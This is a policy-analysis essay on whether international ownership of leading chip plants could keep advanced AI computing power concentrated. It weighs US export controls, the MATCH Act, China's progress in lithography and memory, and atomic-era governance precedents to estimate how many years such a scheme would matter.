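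The chip controls had similar gaps. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for almost 1.5 million chips, about as many as Huawei expects to ship in 2026. The HBM controls also let Chinese buyers stockpile during the month before full compliance.

Policy has also loosened to let China buy Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best Nvidia chip it could buy before. McGuire calculated that getting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself in a year until at least 2028. But few seem to have reached China.

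The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the newest rule to stop companies getting around the chip controls by renting computing power from data centres in third countries (BIS (2026)). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model.

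The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It leaves foundries fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chip is not meant for a data centre, which should make it harder for anyone to repeat Huawei's orders at TSMC. An authority that owned the plants would need similar rules, because a country it refused to supply could otherwise rent chips from a country it supplied.

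### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act would go much further than any existing control on machines. It would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC) in the statute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match the American restrictions. If they didn't, the United States could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. The main targets are ASML, Nikon and Canon (CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*).

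In early December 2026 the MATCH Act was still a bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, three weeks after its introduction (AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). The Senate version, which has two sponsors from each party, went to the banking committee (U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*). Support has grown since press reports in November linked Nvidia's former chief executive to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

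The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. Its trade minister told parliament that the bill might leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). If it passes, he intends to consider countermeasures with the European Union and to ask Washington not to enforce it (Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the EU's trade commissioner said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". An international ownership scheme would need these governments' consent, and they are objecting to a much smaller loss of control over ASML.

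This year China adopted decrees with heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could not obey both governments. IO+ also expects China to restrict exports of critical raw materials.

The ban on servicing would matter more than the ban on sales, at least at first. ASML's installed machines print every advanced chip China makes, as Tom's Hardware points out, and they need spare parts, software updates and regular maintenance. Chinese fabs have been preparing by hiring third-party engineers and buying grey-market parts to rebuild older machines.

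How badly a servicing ban would hurt China's AI chip production depends on how many of the machines that production needs. SMIC's forecast advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month would take only about 38 machines, or an eighth of the roughly 300 in China, even if each processed only the 1,600 wafers a month estimated for Aishengna's slower machine. The government could order fabs making car or television chips to give up their machines for parts. This estimate is optimistic for China, because many of the 300 are probably unsuitable for 7 nm and CXMT needs some of them for memory. But it suggests that a servicing ban would damage China's ordinary chip industry sooner than its AI chip production.

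### Whether controls hold China back or speed it up

There is strong evidence that export controls have held China back so far. SMIC still has no EUV machine seven years after the Dutch blocked the sale, and its newest process is less dense than the one TSMC introduced in 2020. When Huawei wanted dies in quantity, it turned to TSMC despite considerable legal risk. After the United States restricted HBM, memory became Huawei's tightest constraint. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that for years to come China "likely won't be able to" make chips without the machines covered by the MATCH Act.

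There is also good evidence that controls speed up substitution. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate" a domestic lithography machine in its fab. Two years later SMIC was testing one. The share of equipment that Chinese fabs bought from domestic suppliers more than tripled in three years. Naura's revenue rose from 6 billion yuan in 2020 to 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025, about six times the 2020 rate. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. He has an interest in saying so, because ASML would lose up to $9 billion of Chinese sales under the MATCH Act, but Naura's revenue growth supports his argument.

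Both arguments can be right because the effects arrive at different times. A fab that loses access to a machine produces less straight away, but a domestic supplier that gains the fab as a customer needs years of trials before its own machine works well. Suppose a servicing ban halved SMIC's advanced output until 2030 but also brought the arrival of a reliable Chinese immersion machine forward from 2034 to 2032. The ban would look like a success for five years, but it would leave an authority that hoped to control supply throughout the 2030s worse off.

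Substitution also has causes other than export controls. China founded SMEE in 2002 and set national targets for chip equipment in 2015, before any of the measures in the table. Chinese industry observers quoted by Ma say domestic substitution is irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. That is a state newspaper's position, but if it is correct, it undercuts Dassen's argument, because selling China more machines would not slow its toolmakers.

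The H200 was a partial test of whether Chinese companies would buy advanced American chips if allowed to. The United States relaxed its export control on the chip, and Chinese companies still seem to have imported few. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip was a negotiating tactic. That would be harder to believe after another year of low imports if the United States did nothing to block them.

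Lithography will provide a better test, because some Chinese fabs can still import the NXT:1980Di and others can't. If only the restricted fabs buy Aishengna's immersion machines, the controls are creating the demand. If unrestricted fabs buy them too, the demand comes from government pressure or the quality of the machines, and tighter controls would add little to it. The MATCH Act would make this comparison impossible by restricting every Chinese fab.

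The effect of controls also depends on the type of tool. Since controls began, substitution has been rapid in etching and deposition, where Chinese companies already had decent products, but in lithography there have so far been only trials. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, also finds the gap still open in lithography, advanced measurement tools and the leading edge. For now, controls on lithography probably prolong the period of concentration, while controls on etching equipment probably do little to prolong it. The latter could still matter, though, because nobody could properly test a Chinese EUV machine at 5 nm without advanced etching, deposition and measurement tools.

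An authority that refused to sell to China would give Chinese fabs the same reason to help domestic toolmakers as export controls do. It could weaken that reason by reliably supplying China with chips, but only if Chinese officials believed the supply would continue.

### Former employees, theft and second-hand parts

China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times, according to the AI Futures Project. A former ASML employee also took secrets to China, though ASML said the incident was probably not material to its business. ASML said in its 2023 annual report that attacks were becoming more frequent.

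Experienced engineers have probably helped China's chip industry more than technical files have. The seven experts CSET surveyed in 2021 rated skilled staff as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. Sources inside the Shenzhen EUV project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without the knowledge of former ASML employees. Liang Mong Song, SMIC's co-chief executive, had earlier worked at TSMC and Samsung, and he and the engineers he brought with him turned SMIC into a serious foundry. ASML can do little to stop former employees from taking their knowledge to China, because privacy laws limit how far it can track them and a Dutch court can't easily enforce a contract against someone living in Shenzhen.

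ASML bars its main suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, so the Shenzhen team bought second-hand parts through intermediary companies. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them, and earn bonuses when they succeed. Tom's Hardware mentions separate reports of a prototype built around an intercepted light source from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary. That prototype has produced no chips either.

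A servicing ban could add to this, because Chinese fabs that can't get their machines repaired lose little by dismantling them. Critics of the MATCH Act expect the fabs to copy what they find. That would help China mostly with immersion machines, since it has no complete EUV machine to dismantle.

Soviet spying saved a year or two on the atomic bomb. The forecasts for lithography already include part of any similar saving, because the product method starts from a prototype that depended on such help. Further theft could still help with the later stages, for instance by showing how ASML made its light source reliable. But even with stolen drawings, a supplier that has never made a mirror accurate to an atom's width will spoil many before it succeeds. It seems reasonable to subtract another year for EUV, but not five.

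### State funding

The third phase of China's national chip fund, the Big Fund, has about $48 billion, and the government is directing more of it towards lithography and chip-design software. ASML's suppliers had to judge whether EUV would ever be profitable, whereas Chinese suppliers already know that it works and that the state wants it. They can also expect far more orders than ASML's suppliers could at first. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 machines a year, while ASML initially sold tens a year.

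Money helps most with work that several teams can do at once. China can pay for three kinds of EUV light source, and Tsinghua University has reportedly received funds for an accelerator test site in Xiongan. China can also pay fabs for the wafers they ruin while testing a domestic machine. It has more trouble buying experience. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf were among the world's best in their fields before they worked on EUV, while many of the Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. Chinese companies have barely started research on EUV photoresist.

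### Smuggled chips and memory

In November 2026 the Singapore company Megaspeed, under scrutiny over alleged transfers of advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, announced an internal investigation led by outside lawyers (PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026)). The Information has reported more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China connected with Alice Huang, who has since left Megaspeed (*Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*). If an H100-class chip cost $30,000, $7 billion would buy about 230,000 chips, with a fifth as much computing power as China will make for itself in 2026.

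Smuggling weakens control over who gets the chips, but it does not make fabrication less concentrated, because TSMC makes the smuggled chips too. An authority with good records of its customers could reduce smuggling by selling less to suspicious ones. A buyer who relies on smuggled chips also has to keep smuggling in new ones as the old ones age and become outdated.

Huawei can combine smuggled memory with SMIC's logic dies to make chips that would not otherwise exist. The amounts smuggled appear small in 2026, but they would matter more if Chinese HBM production fell behind schedule while SMIC had dies to spare.

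### AI-assisted engineering

AI could change the forecasts more than any factor so far, but there is the least evidence about its effect. The AI Futures Project wrote in June 2026 that coding agents could already help meaningfully with lithography, and called the size of the effect a large source of uncertainty. No published measurement shows how much faster a lithography team works with coding agents.

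Much of the work is software. Millions of lines of code control an EUV machine's lasers, stages and sensors. Engineers also use software to measure wafers and interpret the results, and for computational lithography, which calculates how to distort the pattern on the mask so that the light prints the intended shape on the wafer. Better simulation could let a team discard a poor lens design or process recipe before building anything.

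Other work has to wait for physical trials:

- Mirrors and lenses: a supplier has to polish and coat real ones, then measure them.
- Light source: only a long run shows whether it stays stable for thousands of hours.
- Photoresist: chemists can use models to choose candidates, but have to expose and etch them to find the defects.
- Yield: a fab has to put wafers through dozens of layers and test the finished dies.

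The last of these keeps progress slow. If a wafer takes three or four months to get through a fab, engineers who change an early step get three or four complete results a year. They can test single layers much faster, but some faults appear only in finished chips. AI may help them learn more from each result without shortening the wait.

A simple formula shows how much this limits the gain. If a fraction f of the remaining time goes on software and simulation, and AI makes that part s times as fast, the new time is:

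T × [(1 − f) + f / s]

The product method's midpoint for Chinese 5 nm EUV production is 2038, so T = 11 years from the start of 2027. The fractions below are assumptions, because nobody has published the actual fraction.

| Share of time spent on software and simulation | AI makes it 3 times as fast | AI makes it instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2037 | 2037 |
| 30% | 2036 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2034 | mid-2032 |

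If software is 30% of the work, even writing it instantly would save only about three years. The saving would be smaller if programmers already work alongside the people building the hardware, since finishing the code early does not help a team that is waiting for a mirror. It would be larger if AI also sped up the physical work, for example through automated laboratories that run more experiments and robots that help build the machines. If the physical 70% went one and a half times as fast and the software three times as fast, the date would be 2033. Such a speedup is a serious possibility in a forecast that runs into the late 2030s, and it is the best reason to distrust the later dates.

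ASML, TSMC and Nvidia can use the same AI tools. ASML also has data from EUV machines running in fabs around the world, while a Chinese team has one prototype, and the leaders' countries have far more computing power. So AI might leave China as far behind in chip quality as before, or further. But AI can help a follower make sense of dismantled parts and stolen code, which gives China one advantage, since the leaders have nobody to copy.

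The leaders' gains don't cancel China's, however. If AI lets China build a good 7 nm immersion machine in 2031 instead of 2034, buyers whom the authority has refused could get Chinese chips sooner. Faster progress at TSMC would make those chips a worse substitute, but it wouldn't stop those buyers from getting them.

### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips, could change how concentrated fabrication is in a week, while the factors above would take years.

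China makes roughly 2.5% of the world's AI computing power in 2026. If a war halved production outside China and left Chinese production unchanged, China's share would rise to about 5%. If it cut production outside China by 90%, the share would be about 20%, even if no Chinese fab improved. The loss outside China would depend on TSMC's plants outside Taiwan, on Samsung and Intel, and on whether the South Korean memory makers could still ship HBM. Chinese production would fall too, because Japan and the Netherlands would presumably stop sending photoresist and spare parts.

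If China captured TSMC's plants, it might not get their output. The plants rely on EUV machines that ASML services, on imported materials and on engineers who might leave or refuse to work. SMIC would face a similar problem under the MATCH Act, but its machines are simpler and it knows them well. China would be more likely to gain knowledge and parts it could use in its own EUV programme than a working 2 nm fab.

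The loss would be enormous for an authority that had just taken over TSMC. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries for this reason. An authority could do the same with fabs, and would still have ASML in the Netherlands to equip the new ones, but for several years most of the world's advanced capacity would remain in Taiwan, which China claims.

### A deal on machine sales

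A political agreement could move the dates as far as a technical breakthrough could. Presidents can change most American controls at will, as happened with the H200. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the MATCH Act would make the controls on chipmaking machines very hard to reverse, which its supporters want partly because they fear a political deal.

If the United States and the Netherlands allowed EUV sales to China in 2027 and SMIC matched TSMC's pace, it would be making 5 nm chips in 2030, at least seven years before the earliest date at which the AI Futures Project expects China to make them with its own machines. TSMC was making 5 nm chips three years after ASML shipped its first EUV machine for volume production. SMIC might be faster, since it could hire people who have done this before, or slower, since ASML could supply only a few machines at first.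 ASML made 48 in 2025, and its other customers want them all.

China would then have a leading-edge fab that still needed ASML. Whoever controlled ASML could stop supplying spare parts, and production would decline as the machines wore out. This control would be weaker than refusing to sell the chips, and it would weaken further as Chinese engineers learned to maintain the machines themselves. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and sponsors the MATCH Act, predicts that Beijing would use imported machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. The opposite argument is that a Chinese fab able to buy from ASML would be reluctant to use a worse domestic machine, as Chinese fabs were until the controls began.

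## How long ownership of the leading plants would matter

If an authority owned the leading plants to keep its customers well ahead of everyone else in computing power, ownership would matter for as long as plants outside the scheme made only a small share of the world's new computing power (the relative test). If it instead wanted to prevent a particular project, such as training a dangerous model, ownership would matter only while outside plants made too little computing power for that project (the absolute test).

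In 2026 China makes roughly 2.5% of the world's new AI computing power, so a scheme without China would easily pass the relative test. It would probably fail the absolute test, because Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are enough for several training runs the size of the largest publicly known one.

The tests can give very different results. In an Epoch AI scenario for 2028, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese makers and produces about 11 million H100-equivalents. That would be only 11% of Nvidia's output, but more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI computing power in the world.

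### China's share of new computing power

China's share can rise only if its output grows faster than everyone else's. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's output only about doubles each year from its 2026 level. Nvidia's output also roughly doubles each year to 2028 in Epoch AI's model. If the rest of the world grew at that slower pace, China's share would stay about the same.

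China would also run short of lithography machines before its share became large. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will get 44% of the world's HBM in 2028 and use it to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents. If other designers get as much computing power from each unit of HBM, the world total will be about 220 million. To make a tenth of that, China would need about 150,000 advanced wafers a month at the 12 H100-equivalents per wafer estimated earlier for the Ascend 950. That is nearly twice SMIC's forecast capacity for 2027. Better yields and designs would reduce the number, and Huawei's own fabs would supply some of the wafers. Still, a share of 10% or more probably requires many more immersion machines than SMIC has now. The date when China can build good ones in quantity is therefore a reasonable guide to when a scheme might start to fail the relative test.

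### How many chips a training run needs

Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run is for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may have used more, but little public data exists on them. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run in mid-2026 would have been 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

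An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, but chips never keep that up through a training run. A reasonable assumption for Nvidia chips is 40% of the peak. DeepSeek's experience with the Ascend 910C suggests that Huawei's chips achieve about three-quarters as much as their specifications imply, which makes 30%. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100-equivalent from Huawei would therefore do:

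989 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 2.56 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing the size of a run by this number shows how many chips the run needs. The last two columns show how many such runs Huawei's 2026 output could support at once.

| Training run | FLOP | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Runs on chips with Chinese HBM (120,000 H100-equivalents) | Runs on all Huawei's 2026 chips (880,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
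| Prohibited above this size in MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 390 | 310 | 2,250 |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative estimate) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 59,000 | 2 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 195,000 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Frontier run in mid-2026, on trend | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 980,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Epoch AI made the estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model. The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task.

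If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, the chips it made in one year could not complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in 100 days. But they could complete it in about 163 days, and a government that badly wanted the model would presumably wait the extra two months. Developers have also been training models for longer, which according to Epoch AI accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

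The last column overstates how much training Huawei's chips could support. About 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents are in chips that have no HBM and that Huawei designed for processing prompts. That leaves 500,000, enough for about two and a half training runs of Grok 4's size. A developer would also have to get the software working across all those chips, which DeepSeek could not do.

A frontier project also needs far more computing power than its final training run uses. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the big companies put a lot of computing power into experiments to find out which training methods work best. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power for research, training and serving its customers. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI's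 share was 2 to 3 million, which is two to three and a half years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. By the absolute test, then, China can already make enough chips to copy one model, but it would need several years' production to run a company like OpenAI.

### Lower limits and better algorithms

Some proposals set the limit on training compute far below what a frontier run uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. The draft would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of their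 peak speed.

Owning the leading plants could not enforce limits like these. At 12 H100-equivalents a wafer, SMIC could make the logic dies for a banned run from 33 wafers and those for a 16-chip cluster from two. It probably processes that many advanced wafers in an hour. By this version of the absolute test, advanced fabrication is already not concentrated enough for international ownership.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which governments would find existing chips, move them into monitored buildings and let inspectors check how the owners use them, so it doesn't rely on scarcity. The treaty would also track new chips from the factory onward, which is easier in a concentrated industry because inspectors have fewer factories to watch.

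Better training methods make any fixed limit harder to hold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, keeping the same level out of reach would mean lowering the 16-chip limit to about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two years, and less than one H100 after three. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt anyone could monitor them.

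The same trend applies to larger projects. The table's middle column shows the number of H100-equivalents needed to match Grok 4's capability in 100 days if efficiency keeps improving at that rate. The next column shows the number needed to keep up with the frontier if it keeps growing fivefold a year.

| Year | To match Grok 4's capability | To match the frontier | Huawei's output with Chinese HBM |
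|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 195,000 | 195,000 | Not estimated |
| 2026 | 65,000 | 980,000 | 120,000 |
| 2028 | 7,000 | 24 million | Just under 1 million |

On these figures, Huawei can already make enough chips with Chinese memory to match a 2025 model, and by 2028 its yearly output would be about 140 times the number needed to do so, though it would fall further behind the frontier over the same two years. What an authority could still prevent in 2028 depends on whether the danger begins at a fixed level of capability or comes from having the best model in the world. If it begins at a fixed level, ownership can delay an outsider by only a few years, however far ahead TSMC stays.

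The threefold rate is a historical average, and progress may be uneven. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A country cut off from chips might also find fewer of these improvements, since finding them takes experiments that need chips. But it could use whatever others published or leaked. Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research for this reason, though they admit that doing so is normally a bad idea. An authority that owned only chip plants would have no power to restrict research.

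### Chips already sold

An authority couldn't recall the chips that TSMC's customers have already bought. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Together, these chips could complete 14 training runs the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, though they belong to many owners, who use them for other things. Companies that aren't usually considered frontier developers also hold a lot of the computing power outside China. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

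By the relative test, this stock loses importance quickly. If the world's total computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips will make up 40% of it in one year, 16% in two and 6% in three. An authority that took over in 2031 could almost ignore chips sold before 2027.

Scher and colleagues reject this argument because the risk depends on "the absolute number of unmonitored chips" as well as their share. They are right if the aim is to prevent a project with a fixed goal. As training methods improve, old chips come closer each year to being enough for that project, until they break down, and refusing to sell new chips would not change this.

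Growth also gives the authority more customers to watch. The first model to use over 10²⁶ FLOP came out in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of their developers would buy chips legitimately from the authority's plants.

### How long a scheme takes to set up

No international body has ever owned an industry like this, so the precedents are all for something easier.

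| Precedent | Start and finish | Time |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953, to the agency's founding, July 1957 | About 3½ years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | First American draft, August 1965, to entry into force, March 1970 | About 4½ years |
| START, on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals | Intermittent negotiations, ending in signature in 1991 | 9 years |
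| TSMC's first Arizona fab | Announcement, May 2020, to volume production, late 2024 | About 4½ years |

The IAEA inspects and advises but does not run the world's nuclear plants, and governments gave up much less to create it than they would have under the 1946 plan. Creating it took three and a half years, which would therefore be fast for an ownership scheme. The agency also later needed reinforcement from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force more than twelve years after the agency was founded. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar pair for AI, with an agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement" against the spread of the most advanced chips. It treats the American chip controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of that agreement.

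Building new fabs would affect the timetable if the authority wanted to spread its plants among countries, as the 1946 plan would have done. Otherwise it could buy the existing plants and run them where they are, which would leave most of the advanced ones in Taiwan.

These precedents suggest that the scheme would take either four or nine years to set up. It would take four if governments negotiated as quickly as they did over the IAEA and the authority took over existing plants within months. It would take nine if the talks lasted as long as START's, or if the talks were quick but new fabs then had to be built. If negotiations began in January 2027, which is optimistic, the scheme would be working in 2031 or 2036.

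A sudden crisis could shorten this. The United Nations created its Atomic Energy Commission less than six months after Hiroshima, but the commission was only a place to negotiate, and the negotiations failed. A scheme limited to the United States and its allies might also move faster than the IAEA, which needed Soviet agreement, though the Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act suggests that even allies would need persuading.

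### The years that would be left

The next table shows the time from these start dates to early, middle and late dates for the end of concentration. For lithography, the middle and late dates come from the AI Futures Project's forecast. The early dates assume that China develops its machines one and a half times as fast as ASML did.

| What ends the period (early, middle, late) | Scheme working in | Years left: early | Middle | Late |
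|---|---|---|---|---|
| China can make the chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP (already true) | 2031 or 2036 | None | None | None |
| China can make the chips for a run of Grok 4's size with its own HBM (2026, 2027, 2028) | 2031 or 2036 | None | None | None |
| China has its own 7 nm immersion machines at commercial scale (2030, 2035, 2038) | 2031 | None | 4 | 7 |
| The same | 2036 | None | None | 2 |
| China has its own 5 nm EUV machines at commercial scale (2033, 2039, 2044) | 2031 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
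| The same | 2036 | None | 3 | 8 |

A scheme meant to keep a model like Grok 4 out of reach would be too late in every case. One meant to limit outsiders to a small share of the world's computing power might be useful for four years if it were quick and China's immersion machines arrived in the middle of the forecast range, but it would probably have no useful years if it were slow.

The EUV rows look better, but an authority should be careful about relying on them. They matter if the aim is to keep China from making chips as good as TSMC's. By the time China can do that, it might already have been making a great many worse chips for several years.

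The importance of ownership would decline gradually around each of these dates. If Chinese immersion machines reached commercial scale in 2035, fabs would still need time to install enough of them to affect the world total, and the authority's chips would still be much better. But the authority's bargaining power would start to weaken earlier, as soon as buyers could see an alternative coming.

Finishing negotiations a year sooner would extend the period when ownership matters by as much as a year's delay in China's progress, and the governments concerned have more control over the negotiations. Going from the slow scheme to the quick one would add five years to that period, which few export controls could be relied on to do.

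### If China joins

This assumes that China stays outside the scheme. If China joined, the authority would own SMIC's advanced lines and Huawei's fabs along with TSMC's, and the scheme would cover nearly all known production. The authority would then have to worry about undeclared plants.

A secret plant with one immersion lithography machine could print the dies for a training run of Grok 4's size in ten months, if the machine handled 1,600 wafers a month. The dies would take about 16,000 wafers at the yield assumed for the Ascend 950. China has over 300 such machines, so losing track of a single one could matter.

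Hiding the rest would be harder. The plant would need etching and deposition machines, photoresist from abroad and engineers whose absence from the declared fabs someone might notice. Its chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The run would take about 390,000 Ascend 950DTs, over one and a half times as many as Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM can supply in 2026. A government might hide a small logic fab, but hiding an HBM industry as well seems much less likely. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, an official could divert enough finished chips from a declared plant without building anything.

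Ownership would help the inspectors in the way Barnard and colleagues hoped in 1946, because any advanced fab the authority did not run would be illegal.

China's lag in lithography would still affect how well the authority could count machines. As long as every immersion machine used in Chinese production came from ASML or Nikon, the sellers' records would give inspectors a nearly complete list to start from. Once Chinese companies had built a few hundred of their own, the authority would have to trust the builders' records or take over the builders too. Joining earlier is therefore better, though inspection would still be useful after a late start.

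China could also leave and seize the plants on its soil. If it had 7 nm fabs, stocks of chips and engineers who knew how to use them, it could resume production almost at once. Scher and colleagues point out that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the members had dismantled their chips and the industry that makes them. They chose not to require dismantling because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they accept a shorter warning as a result.

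If China were one of the owners, how long ownership mattered would depend on how soon another country could make its own advanced chips. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. Those estimates assume that AI developers can buy chips. A third country would need far longer to make its own, which is perhaps the strongest argument for including China. No other country outside the American alliances is close to being able to supply itself.

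### What writers on the atomic case say about timing

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) think an early start would not have saved the 1946 plan, because its failure had several causes that would each have been enough. Stalin was committed to a Soviet bomb and opposed to foreign inspectors, and many American officials wanted to keep the American bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result.

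They do find that beliefs about how long the monopoly would last did damage. American officials worried too little about an arms race, partly because they expected to keep the monopoly for many years. One war plan assumed it would last until 1956. Many officials were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. The equivalent mistake with chips would be to treat the late 2030s as a guaranteed date and put little effort into finding out what is happening in Shenzhen.

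Zaidi and Dafoe also explain why a monopoly makes it hard to agree on the order of steps in an agreement. The American plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. China could make the same objection to an agreement that began with a count of its lithography machines. The authority might have to open TSMC's and ASML's records at the same time, although those companies have more secrets worth stealing.

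Zaidi and Dafoe list parity in both nuclear and conventional forces among the very different circumstances in which the United States and the Soviet Union might have reached a bargain. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who say that the Soviet Union saw the 1946 plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their account, the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

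This is a serious objection to hurrying. The scheme would control the largest share of advanced chipmaking while China was weakest, which is also when China would have the most reason to see it as a trap. But waiting for parity would create a problem that it did not create for the NPT, which let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and tried to stop other countries from getting them. An authority that waited until China had its own lithography industry would have to buy or take over two complete supply chains, and by then China would need less from it.

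As a compromise, the authority could offer China a guaranteed supply of better chips than SMIC can make, installed in monitored data centres. The offer would be most valuable to China in the next few years, while HBM is scarce. It would be hard to convince Chinese officials that the guarantee would hold, because American policy on chip sales has changed several times since 2022.

Writers on compute governance, who want to regulate AI through the chips it needs, are more confident about controlling supply. Hatz summarises several of their arguments. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. O'Keefe proposes in "Chips for Peace" that participating countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict other countries' access to essential inputs. Baker thinks verifying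 an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear treaties if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance.

These arguments hold up well for the next few years but less well for the 2030s, because the concentration they depend on may not last. Sastry and colleagues also point out that once somebody releases or steals a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, others can run it without the chips that trained it. This limit doesn't depend on Chinese fabs, and it has no equivalent in the control of uranium.

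Governments may lose interest in international ownership while owning the leading plants would still matter. Hatz finds that several writers agree a powerful new technology can lead governments, for a brief period, to consider proposals they would normally dismiss. Zaidi and Dafoe date this period for atomic technology to 1944–51, but American officials had largely given up on international control by mid-1946, three years before the first Soviet atomic test.

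*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The authority proposed in 1946 was never created, but partial enforcement led to the IAEA, which was much weaker. Partial measures for chips could include a register of lithography machines, or inspections at the few plants that make HBM. Governments could start on either without agreeing who should own TSMC, and an authority that later took over the plants would need both.
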